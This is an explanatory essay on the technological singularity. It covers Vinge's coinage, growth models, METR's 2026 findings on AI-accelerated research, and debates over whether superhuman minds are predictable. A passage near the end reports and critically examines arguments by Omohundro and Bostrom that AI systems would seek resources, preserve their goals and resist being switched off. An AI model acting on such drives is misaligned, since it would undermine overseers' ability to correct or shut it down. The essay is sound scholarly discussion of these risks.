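Multiplying the p = 2 curve's growth rate by (1 − I/100) likewise keeps ability from exceeding 100. At year 10, where the original curve becomes infinite, ability is now about 28. It passes 50 a few months later and levels off just below 100.

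Benford is right that some resistive term will always remove the infinity, but others may only delay it. If the machines lose 5 per cent of their ability to breakdowns each year, the p = 2 curve takes 13.9 years to become infinite instead of 10. It still becomes infinite because growth increases with the square of ability, while losses increase only in proportion to it. Once growth is under way, resistance can prevent the infinity only if it strengthens at least as fast as the feedback.

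Removing the infinity doesn't necessarily remove the explosion either. If the ceiling is a million instead of 100, ability takes almost ten years to reach 1,000 and then less than four days to reach 500,000. The ceiling might make little difference to people living through such a jump. Vinge could therefore accept Benford's mathematics, and he did. He added that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took.

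### No special date on an exponential

Kevin Kelly, who interviewed Vinge for *Wired* in 1995, and the physicist Theodore Modis have both objected that an exponential curve has no special point that could be the singularity. The "knee" where people often see the curve turn upward depends on how much time the graph covers. If a quantity doubles every ten years, a chart of one century looks mostly flat until it rises sharply near the end. On a chart of two centuries, the sharp rise appears near the end of the second century, and the end of the first looks flat. Kelly concluded that a singularity of this kind would always seem near and never arrive.

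This is a good objection to anyone who infers a singularity from a steep chart of computer speeds. It is a weaker objection to Vinge, because his singularity is the creation of superhuman minds, whatever the shape of the curve that leads to it. Similarly, the hour when a river comes over a levee matters to the people who live behind it, even if the river has risen by the same percentage every hour and nothing on the graph sets that hour apart.

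### Looking for a singularity in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that computers were about to cause runaway growth. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate at which the economy doubles in less than four years.

In Nordhaus's model, production uses labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital can replace labour. If it is below 1, labour becomes a bottleneck and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, information capital increasingly replaces labour, and since it also helps to produce more information capital, growth keeps speeding up.

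In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25, held labour constant and let the technology improve by 10 per cent a year. Growth rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were rising by 200 per cent a year, although nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

In the final phase of Nordhaus's model, the growth rate rises exponentially without limit, but output is still finite at every date. Even this model therefore has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

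He then checked American data against what the model implies should happen as a singularity approaches.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Found? | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | No | – |
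| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes | More than 100 years away |
| Fast productivity growth hidden by poor measurement | No | – |

Productivity growth was the clearest failure. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged only about 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that runaway economic growth had not begun by the mid-2010s, when his data ended. His projected dates are much weaker evidence, because he assumed that past trends would continue at their past rates, while the hypothesis he was testing is that they will speed up. He called this projection "a primitive exercise". He also doubted that shortages of energy or materials would necessarily stop the growth. He estimated that the energy needed for a calculation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion between the ENIAC of the 1940s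 and a modern desktop computer.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A whole economy may respond slowly to better machines, so AI research is a more direct place to look for Good's feedback. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is a leading AI developer.

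METR's team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power for training didn't explain the change, and they tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

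A single doubling of the pace isn't enough to determine p. AI tools might have given research one large boost, equivalent to a larger c in the equation, after which progress continues steadily at the new pace. Or each improvement in the models might raise the pace again, which is the feedback that Good described.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires a loop that keeps accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. Better models must supply more research labour, that labour must produce more effective research, and that research must produce better models. The first link now looks much stronger to him. The second is less certain, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and a shortage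 could still hold them back, so he thinks the result "could go either way".

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers may have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithmic research would have to speed up by more than the total, perhaps two to three times. If labour and computing power matter equally in that research, its output rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

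Ideas are getting harder to find, which is a resistive term of the kind Benford expected, so help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. *An Apple Picking Model for AI R and D* adds that AI systems could do research on their own and still run into diminishing returns. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

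In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI systems will surpass the best human researchers at AI research in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down, and they expect an intelligence explosion that year. Their forecast does not require any quantity to become infinite, and it gives a date for an event that the word "singularity" suggests is mysterious.

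### A singularity or a horizon?

Vinge's 1998 explanation of the word "singularity" mixed the metaphor's other two meanings, the failure of a model and the limit of what an observer can see. In a black hole, the model fails at the singularity, while the limit of what an observer can see is the event horizon.

Vinge's picture is closer to a black hole's event horizon than to the singularity inside it. Superhuman minds might understand their own world perfectly well, and so might a human who became one. Only the people left behind would be unable to understand it. Nordhaus also explains the word by comparing the singularity to crossing an event horizon into a black hole, although he defines it in terms of growth rates.

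The event horizon isn't a very good match either. No signal from inside it ever reaches an outside observer, but humans who shared a planet with superhuman minds would receive signals all the time, such as new medicines, new machines and answers to questions. The horizon's position also doesn't depend on how clever or well equipped the outside observers are.

The limit of foresight depends on the observer. Chislenko proposed the name "Concept Horizon" because it "implies a reference to an observer", allows many possible points of entry and has an "ever-elusive position". He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how technology and society were changing. He expected the future to be about as confusing to them and to differ only in how fast it changed.

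Chislenko's horizon resembles the one at sea. A person standing on a beach can see a little under five kilometres, and someone at the top of a 100-metre tower can see about 36. The horizon retreats as an observer sails towards it.

Forecasts work in a similar way. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they are about a thousand times their original size. That takes ten doublings, so the prediction horizon is 20 days away. A forecaster whose measurements are twice as accurate can predict two days further ahead, and both forecasters' horizons move forward by a day with each day that passes.

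A horizon that always stays the same distance ahead can't be an event in history, because nobody ever reaches it. But Vinge's "wall" was supposed to stand at a particular time. Whether a horizon can close in on a fixed date depends partly on the growth curve. Suppose people can foresee the effects of technology only until its power has doubled three more times. If its power grows exponentially at 10 per cent a year, they can always see about 21 years ahead. On the p = 2 curve, people at the start can see as far as year 8.75, those in year 5 to about year 9.4, and those in year 9 to about year 9.9. Nobody can ever see past year 10, so they face a wall at that date.

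Vinge couldn't derive his limit on prediction from a quantity becoming infinite, since he denied that anything did. He based it on the arrival of superhuman minds, which would happen at some definite time whatever the shape of the growth curve. Physics can't establish that such minds would make the future unpredictable, so that claim needs an argument about the minds themselves.

### Other names

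Peter McCluskey, another participant in the 1998 discussion, asked Vinge to change the name. He thought the idea usefully jolted people out of expecting the future to continue in a straight line, but that the mathematical associations of "singularity" encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a sudden jump. He suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension" instead.

Vinge conceded that "probably the greatest weakness" of the word "singularity" was that it implied something was going infinite, which he "certainly did not mean". He liked "the transcendence" because it avoided this problem, though he noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations. "The transcendence" also fits his definition better, since it refers to minds that surpass human ones rather than to the shape of a curve.

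The Australian writer Damien Broderick preferred "the Spike", the title of his 1997 book, because a graph of technology's exponential progress looks like a spike. The name avoids suggesting infinity, but it has the weakness that Kelly and Modis pointed out, since any exponential looks like a spike if the chart covers enough time. Broderick took Vinge's singularity to mean a barrier to confident forecasts of technology, which the shape of a spike doesn't convey.

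Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, and would mostly have to work at their speed. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved. He therefore expected progress to accelerate without a break. Unlike the other names, "Surge" describes a different forecast. If More was right, Vinge's superhuman minds could arrive without suddenly ending the old rules.

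## Must minds greater than ours be unpredictable to us?

Minds greater than ours must be unpredictable to us only in some ways. Nobody can predict every choice of a mind that chooses better than they do, because anyone who could would be able to choose equally well. But people who know what such a mind wants can often predict the outcome of its choices, and they can sometimes check its results without being able to produce them. The arguments support Vinge's mild claim, that a superhuman world would be harder to understand than the past, much better than his strong claim, that humans could know nothing useful about it.

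### The case for yes

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match. If one of its programmers could have predicted every move it would make, that programmer could have played the same moves against Kasparov and done just as well. None of the programmers could play chess at that level, so none could have predicted all the moves.

The same reasoning covers other kinds of choice. Anyone who always knew what the world's best investor was about to buy could buy it too and earn as much. Campbell's letter to Vinge makes sense for a similar reason, since an author who could work out a superhuman character's decisions would be making superhuman decisions. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI theory, applies the idea to machines that design other machines. A designer has to approve a cleverer successor without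 knowing exactly what it will perceive, think or do.

However, the argument only shows that a weaker player must mispredict some of a stronger player's moves. When a chess position has just one legal move, a beginner can predict a champion's choice with certainty.

It also assumes that the predictor works alone. A chess player who cheats by consulting a program on a hidden phone knows exactly what the program would play, and plays as well as it does. A superhuman adviser that truthfully announced each decision in advance would be predictable in the same way.

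A reader of the Arbital entry asks whether a person could predict Deep Blue by doing its calculations on paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and had about three minutes for each move. A person examining one position a second, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move.

### What Yampolskiy proved

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has turned the argument into a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and supposes that some person can accurately predict its decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

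The proof rules out predicting *all* the decisions. Someone who predicted 999 of every 1,000 correctly would not contradict it, although the one they missed might be an important one. Yampolskiy accepts that people may be able to do better than chance. He also defines unpredictability in terms of the specific actions a system takes to reach its goals, so his result doesn't cover predictions about whether it will reach them.

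The proof also needs a time limit, because predicting a mind's decisions doesn't make someone equally smart if the predictions take too long. A person who took 1,100 years to work out Deep Blue's next move would not be considered its equal at chess. With a time limit, the proof is sound, but it establishes only a modest claim.

Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This can't be right in general. A child who has mastered noughts and crosses can be sure of at least a draw against any opponent, however intelligent, because the game leaves no room for greater skill. How much a superhuman mind would surprise us depends partly on how many good options people have overlooked, and nobody knows how many there are in engineering or politics.

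### Betting on the master

A chess novice trying to guess a master's next move may have thirty or forty legal moves to choose from. Even if the novice guessed right half the time, which is generous, the chance of predicting all the master's moves in a 40-move game would be about one in a trillion. But the novice can predict with great confidence that the master will win. Under the standard rating system, a player rated 1,000 points above an opponent can expect to score about 99.7 per cent of the available points.

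Yudkowsky discusses a harder version of this example in *Belief in Intelligence*. He believes that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster, but he is too weak a player himself to tell their moves apart, and in any position he would guess the same move for both. He still expects that if they play each other, Kasparov will probably win. A vast number of possible final positions would fit this prediction, but a vast number of others would prove him wrong, so his belief has real content.

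He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up, even without knowing where the journey began. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there. *Vingean uncertainty* names this combination of less confidence about exact actions and more confidence about the outcome, and rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

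Unpredictability of this kind is different from randomness. In another essay, Yudkowsky imagines a novice who writes down the odds of each move Kasparov might make, and a machine that picks moves at random according to those odds. If the odds are well judged, the machine's moves surprise the novice about as much as Kasparov's do. But the machine will sometimes make moves that Kasparov never would. If it makes a losing blunder on 5 per cent of its moves, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without one, so the novice should bet on Kasparov and against the machine.

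Predicting an outcome this way depends on knowing the goal. If someone had paid Kasparov to lose, the novice's bet would fail because Kasparov is so good at getting what he wants. Chess players usually want to win, but a superhuman mind wouldn't have a goal that everyone already knew.

Knowing a mind's goal also lets us predict only part of the outcome. The novice can be confident of losing, but can't predict which pieces will be left on the board. Similarly, if a superhuman mind were indifferent to something people cared about, knowing the mind's aims might not tell them what would happen to that thing.

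The real world gives a clever mind more options than a chessboard does. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky 2015) calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" in some area if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice still knows that it won't knock over the pieces. People would have much less reason to rule out actions by a superhuman mind that could send messages, hire contractors and write software.

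Understanding a mind's reasons, predicting what it will do, and predicting what will result are different, and someone can do some of these without the others.

| Case | Can you predict the actions? | Can you predict the outcome? | Can you understand the reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice playing a chess master | Rarely | Yes | Partly, if the master explains |
| A passenger being driven to the airport | No | Yes | Yes, with a map |
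| Someone watching a coin toss | No | No | Yes |
| Someone who owns a watch but has never looked inside it | Yes | Yes | No |

In a related essay, Yudkowsky imagines asking someone from the tenth century how people a thousand years later might cool their houses. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room but wouldn't think of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand an exact blueprint of one either, because they wouldn't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure. But they could learn this, as schoolchildren do today. To be strongly superhuman in Vinge's sense, a mind would need to have reasons that we couldn't understand no matter how much we were taught.

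Ten years before he wrote the essay about Kasparov, Yudkowsky was closer to Vinge's view. In his mailing-list post *Re: Singularity* (1998), he counted unknowability as one of four features of his concept of the singularity.

### What an insect knows about people

Vinge liked to compare humans facing superhuman minds with goldfish facing humans. In the discussion that Hanson organised in 1998, several people accepted that the gap might be that large but denied that it made superhuman minds unknowable.

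The programmer Hal Finney argued that humans might predict some simple things about superhuman minds while having no idea what those minds were thinking. His example was insects, which are presumably even further below humans than goldfish are. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, so it means little to say that they don't understand people. But their instincts contain a kind of model of the world, and it works quite well on humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people with nets, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans for a very long time.

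Vinge doesn't seem to have answered Finney directly. Later in the debate, he wrote that the change would probably be comparable to the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, or perhaps a goldfish. He thought the human mind had been flexible enough to cope with earlier changes in technology, but that this one would be different in kind. Finney could accept all of this, because his argument allows for a gap of any size.

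The weakness of Finney's argument is that insects got their model from natural selection, over millions of generations in which individuals with worse models died. The model works as long as people behave like other large animals, and fails when they do something new. A cockroach runs from a footstep but will carry poisoned bait back to its nest. Humans meeting superhuman minds for the first time couldn't rely on inherited habits either, and would have to reason about those minds.

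### Is there another step above human thought?

Hanson argued that goldfish lack this ability to reason, and that they don't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can think abstractly, and their language can describe almost anything, including minds very different from their own. He pointed out how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does, so the limits of one person's memory needn't limit humanity as a whole.

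In an earlier post, *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) described the sciences of mind as supplying concepts for a whole "zoo" of possible minds. People could use these concepts to work out which kinds of minds would be useful and which would win out in competition. The details would be hard to foresee, and he expected predictions to blur into many possibilities, as they usually do. He thought that anyone who believed in incomprehensible gods had to suppose that the most important minds would depend on concepts people couldn't grasp, and that these minds would appear before people had explored much of the zoo.

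Vinge summarised Hanson's central point as being that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, if perhaps slowly. He admitted that his own opposite intuition depended on assumptions about superhuman minds, in particular on comparing them with computer systems spread over many machines. He also suggested that more advanced technology might allow styles of thought radically different from human thought, and Hanson agreed that this was possible.

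The goldfish is a poor example for Vinge's purposes, because a goldfish can't ask whether there is something about people that it fails to understand. But Hanson's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that abstract thought is the last great step in understanding. People know of only one such step because they are the only creatures known to have taken it. Vinge was still using the comparison in 2008, when he told David Orban in an interview that a goldfish couldn't understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. He added that he was still more inclined than most people to think that nobody could see beyond the singularity.

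Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 discussion, used the theory of computation to try to rule out a difference in kind between human and superhuman minds. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single machine can imitate any other computing machine, given a description of it and enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same instructions. If a superhuman mind is a program running on a computer, a patient enough person could carry out all its steps. So Sullivan thought the gap between humans and superhumans would be like the one between a small computer and a big one. Vinge needed a gap more like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and Sullivan saw no evidence for one.

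Another post in the same debate, *Re: The Singularity*, compares humans trying to understand such a mind to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. The old processor could eventually break a code, but the code would have changed by then.

The argument works well against people who expect superhuman AI *because* they think minds are computations. As Hanson and Sullivan both noticed, these people can't then assume that the AI will do something no computation can. Vinge replied that he didn't expect superhumans to discover why anything exists or to calculate with infinite numbers. He considered those a different category of progress, so he and Sullivan mostly agreed on this point.

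But a person could carry out a mind's steps without understanding it. Someone who spent 1,100 years on Deep Blue's calculations would end up with a good move and might have learned nothing about chess. Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold at once. For anyone who has to decide what to do next week, an idea that would take a thousand years to follow might as well be incomprehensible. Sullivan called his thesis "very vague" and added that he might never know if he was wrong.

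### Limits that apply to every mind

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, argued that people may know some things a superhuman mind can't do, even if they can't follow its thoughts.

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. A future is unpredictable in the strong sense only if people have no grounds for thinking any possibility more likely than another. He thought it was ridiculous to call a world with superhuman machines unpredictable in that sense, because the laws of physics alone rule out a great deal.

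Signals can't travel faster than light, for example, or people could send messages into the past. Nielsen also mentioned a result from 1982, when physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Their proof used only elementary facts of quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People may therefore already know enough to work out other limits on future technology, even if they can't predict what that technology will be.

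Other limits come from the theory of computation. In a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, the task is to find the output of an enormous electronic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that, in the hardest cases, the work this takes on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the length of the description, however cleverly the program is designed.

Vinge accepted these examples. He recalled once suggesting, perhaps through one of his characters, that after the Singularity people might be able to achieve any goal they could state and measure. Nielsen had shown him some clearly stated goals that nobody could achieve. But Vinge also raised the possibility, which these limits don't address, that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as intelligent and might take it for a force of nature instead.

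Nielsen's limits are probably the most certain things anyone knows about a superhuman world, but they leave most questions open. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so a message from a superhuman mind on Mars would take at least that long to reach us, but we couldn't use this limit to predict the message's contents. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would change, and noted that people were bad at predicting such changes even in their own societies.

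### Predicting from values

Bostrom thought people could predict the future better by asking what superhuman minds would want. He expected the builders to be able to choose the minds' values, unless someone made a serious mistake. The minds would then use their technology to shape the world according to those values. He therefore suggested listing the values that influential people were likely to hold when someone built the first superintelligence, and treating each as a "track" along which the future might run.

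He also thought that if several independent superintelligences competed, we should be able to predict some of their behaviour using economic reasoning. And he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would cross the Milky Way in about 200,000 years.

Bostrom admitted that people might know a superintelligence's values and still not be able to work out what it would build. If it wanted to maximise pleasure, for example, they might not know what arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what living in such a world would feel like. He allowed that in this sense superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish, but he thought people could still make useful predictions about them.

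Vinge grouped Bostrom with the other critics of unknowability and didn't dispute these forecasts one by one. Later in the debate, though, he imagined a network in which some processes were at least as powerful as a human mind, and doubted that the idea of a lasting individual would survive there. That doubt affects the forecasts, because we can predict what an agent will do from its values only if the agent persists and keeps those values long enough to act on them.

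Forecasting from values also fails if the builders make the mistake that Bostrom mentioned and nobody knows what the values are. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro offered a way round this problem by arguing that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to plant trees could both do more with extra electricity and faster computers, and being switched off would stop either from doing its job. Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot would try to acquire resources and resist being turned off unless its designers took special care.

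Bostrom developed the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed five subgoals that would help with almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In the 1998 discussion he had already described a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn as much of the universe as possible into park benches. If both arguments are right, people may be unable to guess a superhuman mind's final goal but still know a good deal about how the mind will pursue it.

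Philosophers have recently examined the argument more formally. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what rational agents with randomly selected desires would tend to do. He found that they would lean towards keeping their present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list. Christian Tarsney, in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), concluded that the claim that agents will seek power has some truth but may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's final goals, it is often impossible to say which of its options would give it more power. A laboratory is worth more than a newspaper to an agent that wants to cure diseases, but perhaps not to one that wants to win elections. Tarsney thought the claim was more useful for predicting the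 behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power.

These results weaken the forecast but don't make superhuman minds unknowable. Gallow's conclusions are themselves predictions about agents whose desires he didn't know.

*Vico's Singularity* makes a more basic criticism, calling the belief that superhuman machines will be "intelligent, reasoning beings" a superstition that lets people set limits on what the machines might do. This matters because the forecasts based on values and subgoals all assume agents that pursue goals fairly consistently. Knowing about subgoals wouldn't help anyone predict a system with no stable goals. But such a system might also be bad at carrying out long plans, so the assumption probably holds best for the minds that could change the world most.

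### Checking what people could not find

People can sometimes learn from a mind without predicting or understanding it. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. If someone suggests 83 and 97, checking the answer takes less than a minute and doesn't require knowing how that person found it.

The same can be true of much harder problems. Suppose an AI system proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades and writes the proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

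In Lean, each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program can check this without any insight into the subject. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture they had in mind, but this is usually far easier than proving it. They can then be confident that the conjecture is true, even if they don't trust the system that proved it or understand the proof.

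Such a case would resemble the chess game in that mathematicians had conjectured the result but couldn't have predicted the steps of its proof.

A proof like this would show that people can learn from a mind that outperforms them. It would be weaker evidence about strong superhumanity, because it would answer a question that humans had asked, in a language that humans designed. Experts could study it step by step and might eventually understand it as well as any other difficult proof. Even after decades of failure, a human might still have been able to find it. The proof would therefore be consistent with the system having only Vinge's weak superhumanity, meaning that it thinks as humans do but faster.

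A strongly superhuman mind could also write proofs in Lean, and the checker would work just as well on those. People would then know that a theorem was true without ever being able to understand why. But this only helps with questions people can state precisely, and most important questions aren't like that. If a superhuman mind recommended a new constitution, or a treatment that would take fifty years to show its full effects, no program could confirm that the advice was good. People would have to judge it by the mind's record and what they knew of its aims.

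### If nothing could be known

Bostrom also made a practical objection to the strong claim. If people can't know anything about the world after the singularity, they can't know how anything they do now will affect it. They would then have no reason to try to bring it about one way rather than another.

Suppose a government has to choose between a careful AI project and a reckless one that is slightly cheaper. If it knows nothing about what will follow, it has no reason to think the careful project is more likely to turn out well. It can compare them only on cost, so it should choose the reckless one. The strong claim therefore counts against every precaution that costs money.

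Even a little knowledge is enough to change this. If a good outcome is worth a million times the extra effort of being careful, and care raises the chance of that outcome from 50 to 51 per cent, then the extra percentage point is worth 10,000 times the effort. People can make this choice without being able to describe the superhuman world, as long as they have some reason to think that care helps.

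The strong claim could still be true, and people could be as helpless as it implies. But anyone who holds it can't consistently recommend precautions the way Vinge did.

Bostrom also shared Hanson's worry that the idea of unpredictability had become a "mental block". The futurist Anders Sandberg complained that many discussions ended as soon as someone said nobody could predict anything about the world after the singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending an argument by appealing to the will of God.

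Vinge was still trying to hold both positions in 2008. He told Orban that people couldn't trace the causes and effects that would make one technology more dangerous than another, and that this could reduce some to "quivering inaction" and turn others into fanatics for suppression. But he also said that if the transition took years, what humans did would affect the outcome. They might become more intelligent along the way, and then it might not matter that they couldn't have understood the result when they started. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him much the same at the 1982 conference where Vinge first used the word "singularity". Moravec agreed with everything except the name, because he intended to take part in the change and expected to understand quite clearly what was going on.

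## How did one word come to name several different ideas?

The people who took up the word after Vinge kept different parts of his idea. The Extropians, a movement of technology-minded futurists in the 1990s, mostly kept the speed of change. Ray Kurzweil kept the speed too, and added a date and a forecast of what would come afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher David Chalmers kept the intelligence explosion that Good had described. In 2010 Chalmers used "singularity" throughout a long paper without implying that anything would be unpredictable.

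### The Extropians

Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and it gave many of its readers a name for views they already held. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues write in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* that Extropians tended to favour technologies that other people found a little weird, such as life extension and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Extropians also had a busy email list, where Hanson held the open debate with Vinge in September 1998.

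Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey wrote the FAQ's answer to "What is the Singularity?" McCluskey was also the participant who asked Vinge to change the name. They describe a feedback loop in which an invention such as farming supports a larger population, and the additional brains produce the next invention sooner. But they expect progress to slow down as it approaches fundamental limits such as the speed of light. Progress must be fastest at some time in between, and they call that time the Singularity because it happens only once.

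Under this definition, the Singularity could happen without anyone building a superhuman mind, because any history that begins and ends slowly has a fastest period. That period could even be in the past. In the data Nordhaus examined, American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s. If it never exceeds that peak, then by that measure the Singularity has already happened.

The FAQ also gives a usual guess for the date, about 2035, and supports it with a calculation. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, each with a thousand connections that can fire a thousand times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ signals a second. In 1998, a hundred personal computers cost about as much as hiring one engineer, and together they handled about 2 × 10¹² bits a second, some 50,000 times less. If the computing power available at that price doubles every two years, the gap closes in about 32 years.

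However, the calculation estimates when machines would start adding quickly to the world's supply of thinking, which is a different event from the one in the definition. If the proposed feedback loop is right, progress should then speed up, so the fastest period would come later, perhaps much later. The FAQ partly allows for this by calling 2035 the "near edge" of the Singularity.

Readers of the mailing list had trouble working out what the word meant. In July 1998 Bryan Moss wrote that he kept hearing about the Singularity there but wasn't sure he understood it. He had seen it described as a population that goes to infinity, as AI that speeds up the design of better AI, and as a superintelligence that emerges from the internet. Otherwise, he said, people treated it as the point beyond which they couldn't predict. Another member suggested in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* that a singularity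 was only the horizon of anyone's vision of the future, not a destination. Anders Sandberg, a regular participant, wrote on his *Transhuman Page* that there was "no clear definition". He also quoted a joke glossary that called the Singularity "the Techno-Rapture" and a black hole in the Extropian worldview.

### Yudkowsky's runaway

Sandberg's page links to Yudkowsky's "dramatic, original and somewhat irritating" essay "Staring into the Singularity" (1996). Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. Once machines as capable as people do the designing, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers quotes the passage, which ends "Six months - three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity."

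The intervals add up to four years, so "Singularity" here is the date at which the calculated speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky was using the word in its mathematical sense, which Vinge disowned two years later. The argument doesn't depend on unpredictability, and Yudkowsky even offered a date, 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing either the date or the extrapolation from hardware.

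For a while, Yudkowsky's concept also included unpredictability. His 1998 post listed unknowability as one of the concept's four features. By March 2002 his definition was stricter. When a member of the Extropians list suggested that the singularity approaches as technology grows and people understand it less, Yudkowsky replied that the Singularity "*is* IA and AI, by definition", where IA stands for intelligence amplification. He meant the time when technology improves on human intelligence, so people who merely fell behind their own inventions would not have reached it.

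*The Singularitarian Principles* also changed the meaning of "Singularitarian". The word had meant someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who thinks that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. This fits his definition of the event much better than it fits the horizon, because people can work to build a mind, but it's hard to see how they could work toward a limit on their own foresight.

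### Sandberg's three meanings

Sandberg tried to separate the varieties, and Damien Broderick passed on the result in his 1998 comments on Vinge:

- In a *transcension*, people become more than human, by augmenting themselves or copying their minds onto computers, and turn into something completely different and unknowable.
- At the *inflexion point*, the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off.
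- The *prediction horizon*, or wall, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on.

The inflexion point is what the Extropian FAQ called the singularity. Sandberg's later survey, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), gave an equation for it in which knowledge grows in proportion both to what people already know and to what remains to be found. Growth is therefore fastest when people know half of all there is to know.

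The other two ideas involve a future that people can't know, but for different reasons. In a transcension, the new beings are beyond human understanding. A prediction horizon might come only from the speed of change, and people could still understand the world beyond it when they got there. Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of the three ideas, because people saw it as destiny and felt helpless. He was referring to this version when he complained that believers treated the singularity like the will of God.

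Vinge agreed that people could reasonably use the word in several ways. He said his own use was "limited to one particular form of progress", the creation of superhuman intelligence, and its consequences. But he had also accepted the wall as part of his meaning, so his singularity combines elements of Sandberg's transcension and prediction horizon. In the same discussion, Bostrom divided the ideas into a different set of three, which leaves out the inflexion point and treats speed as a separate idea.

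### Kurzweil's date

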